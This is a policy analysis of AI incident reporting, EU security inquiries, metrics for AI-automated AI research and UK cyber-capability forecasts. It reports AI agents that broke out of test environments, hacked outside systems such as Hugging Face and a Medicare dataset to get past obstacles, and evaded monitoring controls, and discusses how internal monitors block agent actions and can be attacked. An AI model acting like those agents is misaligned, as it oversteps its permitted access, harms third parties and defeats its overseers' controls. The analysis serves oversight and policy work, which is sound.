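The notice of 10 September came too late to protect the files the agent had read, but it could still help prevent other attacks through the same flaw. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. OpenAI held its information for at least 29 days, about 70 times as long. Even a 72-hour deadline is about seven times longer than those 10 hours, so a developer that finds an unfixed vulnerability in someone else's system should tell the owner immediately and file the full report later.

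An incident report can also give early warning of what similar agents will do next. In June, an agent with reduced safeguards met an obstacle and broke into an outside system to get past it. In July, hundreds of agents with reduced safeguards did something similar to Hugging Face on a much larger scale. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach within 15 days, the report would have arrived by 3 July, at least eight days before the Hugging Face attack began. Officials could have asked OpenAI to isolate its agents before running more tests, though they might well have dismissed a leak of public health statistics as unimportant.

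None of the deadlines in the three laws would have produced that report, because they all start when the developer learns of the incident, and OpenAI seems to have learned of this one in August. Starting the deadline at discovery also gives companies a slight incentive not to look for incidents. The remedy is to require developers to monitor their agents, which OpenAI has since begun to do more strictly, and to have a way to check that the monitoring works.

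As a simple check, every report could give the date the incident happened and the date the developer noticed it. In the Medicare case, the gap was up to 54 days. Officials could track this gap over time without knowing how many runs took place, and a developer whose gap stayed long would be a good candidate for an inspection. However, the latest figures would always understate the gap, because the incidents that take longest to find would still be missing.

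## The European Commission's questions about security practices

Unlike Australia's government, the European Commission has the power to demand answers from AI developers. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 and first used it about three weeks later, when it asked around ten developers how they protect their most advanced models. By early December it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions and was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both, but it had not publicly ordered any company to make changes.

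### Who had to answer, and about what

The AI Office sent the requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described them two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The security questions covered four subjects:

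1. how the developer protects its models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model
2. how much access it gives to outside evaluators
3. what it does with their safety recommendations
4. how it monitors the use of a model after release

Early reports differed on which companies had to answer the Commission's security questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cited a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv reported that only some developers of the most advanced models got the security questions, while more than 30 companies got separate questions about copyright.

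In October, Virkkunen put the security group at about ten companies and the copyright group at about 20 (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*), so the figure of 30 seems to be the total. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. She also told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some leading developers, which may explain why one of them would have been left out.

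All the companies had replied by 9 November, and the Commission has announced no step based on those replies. By then it was focused on the summer's breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about them, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones happened in Europe, which models caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices since, as reported in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

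The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the AI Act requires. But Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission still lacked complete information, had learned of some cases from the press, and believed that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If companies didn't know, even their honest answers to the August questions could have been wrong.

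OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission's questions on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter expected the Commission to open proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. The breaches probably explain the expected proceedings better than anything the companies wrote about their security in August.

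### From a question to a recall

The AI Act gives the Commission four powers over general-purpose models, and each tends to build on the one before.

**Information requests (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Under *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

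**Evaluations (Article 92).** If the developer's answers are insufficient, or if the Commission's Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. The developer must give the evaluators access, which can include source code. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. This power is more useful for assessing what a model can do than how secure it is, because experts who query a model learn little about who can enter the data centre or copy the weights.

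Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three kinds of measures the Commission can take under Article 93. It can require a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also hold a structured dialogue first and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but it can order compliance without an evaluation. Developers of models with systemic risk have a duty to maintain adequate cybersecurity, so the Commission could order them to fix weak security without evaluating their models.

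Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act or for ignoring a request, giving false answers, refusing access or disobeying a measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum for false answers, but that figure comes from Article 99, which covers other kinds of companies.

| Answer about security | What the Commission could do |
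|---|---|
| None | Send a second request, then fine the company |
| Vague or incomplete | Ask again, evaluate the model, or fine the company |
| Admits a weakness | Accept binding commitments, order a repair, or fine the company |
| False | Fine the company, if anyone finds out |
| Reports that someone has stolen the weights | Order better protection for other models; a recall cannot bring the weights back |

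A different answer could therefore lead to a different official action, whereas it was never clear that the American reports on training compute could have that effect. But the Act leaves every step to the Commission's judgment, and the process may be slow. Christoph compares it with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Wilson Sonsini notes that AI developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

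Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers unreleased models, because it exempts research. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for this, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale.

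The dispute matters a great deal for theft because someone can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and losing an unreleased model may be more dangerous than losing a released one. Under the official's reading, the Commission would have to wait until a theft affected the EU market.

### What a security level means

The best-known scale for judging a developer's answer comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing its weights.

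| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is easiest |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The final EU Code of Practice doesn't name a RAND level, although an earlier draft referred to SL3. Each developer that signs the code sets its own security goal, which must cover at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. That is close to SL3, but the developer decides how capable to assume those attackers are.

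Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 recommended controls broadly in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking. It recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 described the controls it expected for a model rated "High" but gave no RAND level.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, was meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or state-sponsored teams that target the company specifically. It is therefore similar to SL3 for outside attackers but weaker for insiders, a difference that an official who saw only the label would miss.

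### Insiders, suppliers and untested controls

None of the companies' 2026 incidents is publicly known to have involved stolen weights. A developer could protect its weights well and still run badly isolated tests, so the incidents don't prove that any developer's claimed security level was false. But they exposed weaknesses that a claimed level would not have revealed.

An AI agent that works inside a company's network is in some ways an insider, because it has legitimate access to some systems and can look for ways into others, as OpenAI's agents did when they turned back to the company's own network. RAND wrote its levels mainly with human attackers in mind, while the Commission's question about theft explicitly includes AI systems. A developer that claims SL3 because it vets its staff and limits their access may have no equivalent safeguards for its agents.

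Suppliers can also undo a developer's precautions. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic's models reached the real internet because a testing partner, Irregular, had set up its environment wrongly. The models then got into three organizations with fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Even an accurate description of Anthropic's own systems would not have included this mistake, because it was in Irregular's systems.

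A claimed security level also doesn't show whether the controls work or are turned on. OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in internal software while the company was not monitoring their reasoning. In an answer written in August, OpenAI could have truthfully listed the stricter controls it introduced after the attack, but an agent got past one of them in September.

More specific questions would have helped. The Commission could ask when someone last attacked a given control, whether that person worked for the developer, what they found, and which systems run without the control. A company that has never tested a control would have to admit it or lie, and Article 91 makes lying punishable.

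### The case for ordering repairs

An official who receives an alarming capability result has few good options. An order cannot make a model worse at hacking, so the main choices are to delay the model, restrict it or warn others. Security weaknesses are an unusually good subject for an order because a developer can fix them before any harm occurs and while its product stays on sale. The developer also has its own reasons to fix them, since a thief would take its most valuable asset.

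In the first section's example, delay made sense only if the probability of danger was above 10%. Suppose a security repair costs a tenth as much as the delay and would prevent the whole loss. Ordering the repair then makes sense if the probability is above 1%. If the repair would prevent only half the loss, the threshold is 2%, well below the 5% probability that the government started with.

This argument supports issuing orders much more than asking questions. A government that puts the danger at 5% should order such a repair whatever the developer says, so the developer's answer would not affect the decision. The simplest policy is to require all developers to take cheap precautions, such as having two people approve any copying of the weights. Questions are useful mainly for expensive precautions, which a regulator would want to demand only from developers that lack them.

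A developer also cannot install those precautions on demand. RAND concluded that protecting weights against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. An order to reach SL4 by next month would therefore be pointless, and compliance with an order to "reach SL3" would be as hard to check as a developer's claim to have reached it. The Commission would do better to order particular controls, with a deadline and a test for each.

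### Who checks the answers

Suppose that six of ten developers have sound security and four don't. When the Commission asks, all six say their security is sound. One of the other four admits a weakness, and three say their security is sound, perhaps sincerely. Among the nine developers that claim sound security, the probability that any given one is weak is 33%, down only slightly from 40% before the Commission asked. If an upgrade is so expensive that the Commission would order it only when the probability of weak security is above 50%, it would order an upgrade only from the developer that admitted a weakness.

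If an auditor examined all ten, caught 80% of the weak ones and wrongly failed 10% of the sound ones, the Commission would order upgrades from an average of 3.8 developers, 84% of which would need them. These numbers are invented, but in general the Commission should act on an admission of weakness and give little weight to a claim of strength, because sound and unsound developers both claim to be strong.

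The AI Office could do some of this checking itself, although Pisonero Hernández reported in June that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is about four people for each company that received the security questions, even if they did no other work. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, according to Mätzler. This gives it an easy way to check what companies say about their own security, since an engineer who knows that a control is switched off can report it without waiting for an inspection.

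Illinois's law SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. The voluntary White House Accord calls for auditors at least a year earlier.

An auditor who only reads policies and interviews managers would mostly repeat the company's own description. One who tries to copy the weights, or tests whether an agent can escape a test environment, would produce evidence that officials could act on. Like California's evaluators, auditors also usually depend on the companies that pay them.

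A strict audit could also help officials outside Illinois. Article 91 lets the Commission request any information it needs to assess compliance, which could include an auditor's report. If a developer had described its security to the Commission more favorably than its auditor did, it would have to explain the difference and could be fined for a misleading answer.

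## Company figures on AI doing AI research

The Commission's security questions partly concerned the theft of models. A developer can also do a lot with a model that only its staff use, including build the next one, and notices tied to a release don't cover this. The American review window opens when a company plans to share a model with partners, and the EU's Model Report is due when a model goes on sale.

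The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, and that they were behind a recent speed-up in its research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model, if misaligned or compromised, could manipulate safety research, put exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors. Faster research also brings the next dangerous model sooner than officials planned for. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help.

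Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only direct evidence from inside the companies can. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published some of this evidence since September. No government appears to have said how it would respond to any of the figures.

### What California asks for

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the Office in writing of another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act also calls for confidential quarterly summaries. The EU Code of Practice requires the Model Report to describe how the developer has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but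 developers don't have to file that report before the model goes on sale.

California doesn't specify what a summary must say about internal use. Because SB 53 uses "catastrophic" only for harm on a very large scale, a company whose research had doubled in speed could truthfully report a low catastrophic risk without mentioning the speedup. This could realistically happen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

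### What the companies measure

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's research tasks on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines the levels, which run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

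According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models for the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself makes the yes-or-no judgment of whether a system meets this definition. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that Sam Altman had set the goal in October 2025.

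The company also published a more continuous measure. Its research organization logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labor, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents were still putting in less effort than people. But among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. Agents also rarely did high-level planning.

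Anthropic also has a threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

| Measure | What it counts | Who rates it | Reported value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | Share of research work that Claude leads | Anthropic, using its own models | 26% in August |
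| Anthropic's threshold | Whether progress has doubled in speed | Anthropic | Not met in August |
| OpenAI's research intern | Whether a system can do certain tasks | OpenAI | Met in September |
| OpenAI's agent effort | Agent-workdays per eight hours of human labor | OpenAI | 3.1 in mid-August |

### Why the companies' figures don't compare

OpenAI's agents log 3.1 workdays for each human workday, which works out to 76% of logged work (3.1 / 4.1). This share is about three times Anthropic's 26%, but the two are not directly comparable because OpenAI's includes work by agents that needed constant correction or pursued failed approaches, while Anthropic's counts only work that Claude mostly completed.

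Reversing the exercise gives the opposite ranking. Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August, which equals 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day. If the company had 3,000 researchers and engineers (an invented number), that would be 30 agent shifts per person per day, about ten times OpenAI's ratio. OpenAI may also count agent time differently.

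Both companies admit that the measures are immature. OpenAI wrote that it was "still learning how to measure" research by agents (Cawley 2026, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). Anthropic suggested that other developers reproduce its index and have third parties validate the results (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). These steps would help, but each company would still be sorting its own tasks. A company that split its coding work into many small tasks could get a higher score than one that recorded the same work as a few large projects.

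### A 26-fold rise that leaves the threshold unmet

Anthropic reported that the share of work Claude leads rose at least 26-fold in six months, and that the company had not crossed its threshold. Both can be true, because the index counts tasks above a cut-off, while the threshold concerns the speed of the whole process.

Suppose that research consists of tasks done one after another. If AI speeds up a share pᵢ of the work by a factor sᵢ, the overall speed-up is:

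S = 1 / Σ (pᵢ / sᵢ)

In the table, work that Claude leads goes ten times faster and work it collaborates on goes 1.5 times faster. Both factors are invented, as is the split of February's work between the lower two rows.

| | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads (10 times faster) | 1% | 26% |
| Claude collaborates (1.5 times faster) | 89% | 64% |
| No speed-up | 10% | 10% |
| Overall speed-up | 1.44 | 1.81 |
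| Twofold threshold | Not met | Not met |

The index rises 26-fold while the overall speed rises by about a quarter. The overall speed-up also depends heavily on how much faster people work when Claude only collaborates, which the index leaves out. If that factor were 2 instead of 1.5, the overall speed-up in August would be 2.24, and Anthropic would have crossed its threshold with the same index.

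Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much more productive staff would have to be to double the overall pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough. By the autumn, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model put their own productivity gain at about 12 times, on average. That is well past Redwood's threshold but less than a third of Anthropic's. The employees' answers came from informal Slack polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging how long their work would have taken without help, so I would not put much weight on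 the 12-times figure.

### What quarterly reports would have shown

If Anthropic had sent the index to California every three months, in February, May and August, the first report would have shown a share under 1% and the last 26%. The May figure would have been about 14% if the share grew by the same number of points each month, or about 5% if it grew by the same factor each month.

An official who saw 1% and then 5% would have noticed a change but could not have predicted the August figure well. Another four-point increase would give 9%, while another roughly fivefold increase would give 26%. A third report would have shown which projection was closer, but by then Claude would already have been leading a quarter of the work.

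Reporting only whether the threshold had been met would have been even less useful. Three reports of "not met", in February, May and August, would look like stability even if the underlying speed-up had risen from 1.4 to 1.97. The 1.4 is illustrative, but METR calculated the 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The private version of Anthropic's August report, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version stated only that the figure was below 2.

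For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and interview Anthropic researchers. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

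If that interval is read loosely as a range of probabilities, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is roughly 40% to 55%, so whether a rule set at exactly 2 took effect would be close to a coin toss. The estimate also depends on the starting point. In the spring, moving it from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 more than doubled Anthropic's estimate, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*.

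The outside check was also slow. On 5 November, 113 days after the date it was assessing, METR published its view that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

### The disclosure list of Charnock and colleagues

Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap in the laws by listing what developers should disclose about internal use. They wrote their paper for a 2026 workshop on AI governance research, before most of these figures came out. They cover any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even if the public can use it too. This is sensible, because giving customers access to a model doesn't make its use inside the company safer.

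| Category | Examples | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on research benchmarks; share of computing that goes to internal models | Indicates the danger and the pace of progress | Reveals strategy and may push competitors to speed up |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models run without human steering | Indicates how bad an internal accident could be | Reveals workflows and may attract regulators |
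| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to fool the monitors | Lets outsiders judge safeguards and find weaknesses | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to bad behavior | Shows whether the company is managing the risk | Discourages candid self-examination |

They think developers can handle most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details privately to regulators or auditors. They would prioritize four disclosures: which worrying behaviors the company watches for and how it plans to respond, how internal models differ in capability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly.

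Anthropic has since published some of this. In August its monitor checked every action by its research and engineering agents before they carried it out. Out of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags one or two in every 1,000, or roughly 100,000 a week. About 50 of those reach a human, so people read roughly one transcript in every one to two million. Whether that is alarming depends on how good the automated review is, which the figures don't measure.

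Charnock and colleagues concede that officials may be unable to verify what a company reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published safety frameworks create a record that could later embarrass them. That seems optimistic, since a framework describes how a company assesses risk and an understated figure would rarely contradict it. Testing is a better check. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, which the company could not have reported itself.

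### Would any value lead to an official action?

The federal government could soon ask for similar information. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed it in October, while Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force was working out how the government should deal with developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation had earlier criticized SB 53 for lacking a systematic way to verify compliance, and a federal rule would have the same weakness unless officials could check what companies disclosed. OpenAI has also called for a law requiring developers to publicly disclose their progress in using AI for AI research.

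These proposals concern what officials should know, but none of the bodies that might receive the figures, including California's Office of Emergency Services, the AI Office, CAISI and Clayton's group, has publicly named an action it would take if Claude led 50% of Anthropic's research or if progress doubled in speed. Ziosi lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges that California still has to respond to. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set the stated thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research, and each company judges its own models against its own thresholds. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

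It isn't obvious what action a government should take. Halting internal use would be very costly, and officials would have to justify it with a figure that could be 1.5 or 2.8. Stationing evaluators inside the company is cheap enough that a worried government should do it at 5% as readily as at 26%.

Officials could more plausibly use the figures to decide how often they need reports. A 90-day interval made sense when progress was slower. To see the same amount of progress between reports, officials would need one about every 60 days if progress were 1.5 times as fast, every 47 days at 1.9 times and every 32 days at 2.8 times. An error in the estimate would then create some extra paperwork, and no company would have a strong reason to report 1.97 instead of 2.

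### Early warning and trade secrets

The case for early warning is fairly strong. METR saw no significant bottleneck to the acceleration and found some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The estimated speed-up was about 1.7 with public models alone and about 1.9 once recent internal models were added, according to thezvi. An official who relied on released products would have seen an older and slower trend.

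However, the evidence behind the figures is commercially valuable. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap and make the risks worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy.

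The roadmap argument is a reasonable objection to publication. It is much weaker against a confidential report to a government, which doesn't train competing models, though it could leak the report. The argument also applies mainly to the causes of the speed-up, most of which officials don't need to know. They mostly need to know how far a company's best internal model is ahead of its public one, and whether the gap is growing.

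Benchmark scores are also the closest of these figures to a common measure, since every company's models can be run on the same tests. Benchmarks become too easy, so someone would have to keep replacing them. But CAISI already evaluates unreleased models from several developers, and it could run one set of tests on each company's best internal model every quarter without asking how the company built it.

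## UK forecasts of AI cyber capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the same hacking tests on each new model, so it can estimate how fast models are improving as well as how good they are. It publishes a doubling time, which is how many months it takes for the best models to become able to complete tasks twice as long. The estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends", and AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

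AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, warns against reading it as a forecast. But officials have to plan for next year's models, and in April 2026 ministers began citing the trend in AISI's figures for that purpose.

### From test scores to a doubling time

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the May update, explains the method.

1. AISI collects self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest.
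2. It runs each model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. It calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which is the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.
4. It takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons.

The curve has the form H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d), where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time.

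The second step depends on developers giving the AI Security Institute (AISI) versions of their models with the safeguards turned off, as well as models that are not on general sale. With public models alone, the May update would have included GPT-5.5 but not Mythos Preview. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so either company could stop supplying models and leave a gap in the curve.

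The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so AISI could not estimate with any precision how long a task either model could handle.

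The estimates also depend heavily on the token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July, reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14 and makes the trend for the past year's models about 60% steeper. In November, a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on a harder AISI test used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6 and 50 million about $115, and a serious attacker would be unlikely to stop at $6.

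AISI keeps the low limit because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for comparing models, but officials who want to know what an attacker could do need the higher figure.

### What the doubling time does to a date

Over twelve months, a doubling time of eight months multiplies task length by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. A doubling time of 4.7 months multiplies it by 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9. The time until models reach a chosen task length L is:

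t = d × log₂(L / H₀)

The table starts from 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, which was released at the end of September 2025. The last column uses the four-month figure that British ministers gave in April.

| Task length | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | January 2027 | End of June 2026 | May 2026 |
| 2 hours | September 2027 | November 2026 | September 2026 |
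| 8 hours | January 2029 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The gap between the first two trends is about 10 months for two-hour tasks and 16 months for eight-hour tasks. It grows by 3.3 months with each further doubling of task length.

According to AISI, the best models had reached roughly two hours at the same token limit by early July 2026. That is more than four months earlier than the 4.7-month trend projects and 14 months earlier than the eight-month trend does. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat behind the best models at release, in which case the projections start too low and the real gaps are smaller.

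The token limit shifts the dates by about as much as the revised trend did. A 14-hour horizon is 2.8 doublings above a two-hour one, or 13 months of progress at the February rate.

### How other forecasters did

Several outside estimates agree that progress was fast but differ on the rate. A Lyptus Research study, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, tested ten security professionals and found that these capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, at 50% success. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

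People asked to make predictions did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and members of the public, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. They predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year on METR's software tasks, which cover more than hacking. The best score when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

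Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. AISI calculates that METR's horizons had been doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, they would have reached about six hours by December, so the median expert was predicting a marked slowdown. The same experts expected models to reach eight-hour tasks around 2030, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

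The panel was also partly forecasting something that had already happened, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened. With a published METR score, the panel would have known most of what it was trying to predict.

AISI had better access, but its forecasts were also too cautious. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun rolling out in September, solved it in all 11 runs it completed. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI admitted progress had been faster than it forecast, even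 though it had kept raising its forecasts all year.

The test was easier than AISI intended. A badly configured router let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones, and no human team was defending the network. The prediction might have been correct if AISI had built the network it intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, so the improvement between models was probably real.

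After these results, AISI wrote that there was "currently no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is close to a forecast and much stronger than AISI's position in May.

### Which disclosures would help most

Developers could supply four kinds of information that AISI lacks or gets late. The sizes in the table are rough and come from the figures above or the calculations below.

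| Disclosure | What it would improve | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at larger token budgets | Estimate of current capability | 7-fold |
| Results from successive checkpoints of unreleased models | Notice of a break in the trend | 2.8-fold, for Mythos Preview |
| Speed-up from research automation | Future growth rate | 14-fold to 140-fold growth a year, instead of 5.9-fold |
| Planned compute and training dates | Timing of the next jump | Weeks or months |

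AISI can run the larger-budget tests itself, but they are expensive, and it is trying to predict their results from smaller-budget runs. Developers already test their own models extensively and could report how scores rise with the budget.

Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, would have helped most in early 2026. In February, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the model that would break the trend. On Epoch AI's measure, the model was seven months ahead, which is a factor of 2.8 at AISI's February rate. The uncertainty AISI reported (4.1 to 5.0 months) makes a difference of only a factor of 1.4 over a year. If Anthropic had shared results in February, AISI could have learned of the jump about six weeks before the announcement. The date AISI first got access is not public.

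The same problem recurred in November, when AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from the 10th to the 13th and OpenAI launched the model mid-month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Results that arrive a few days before launch add to the record of past progress but give almost no warning.

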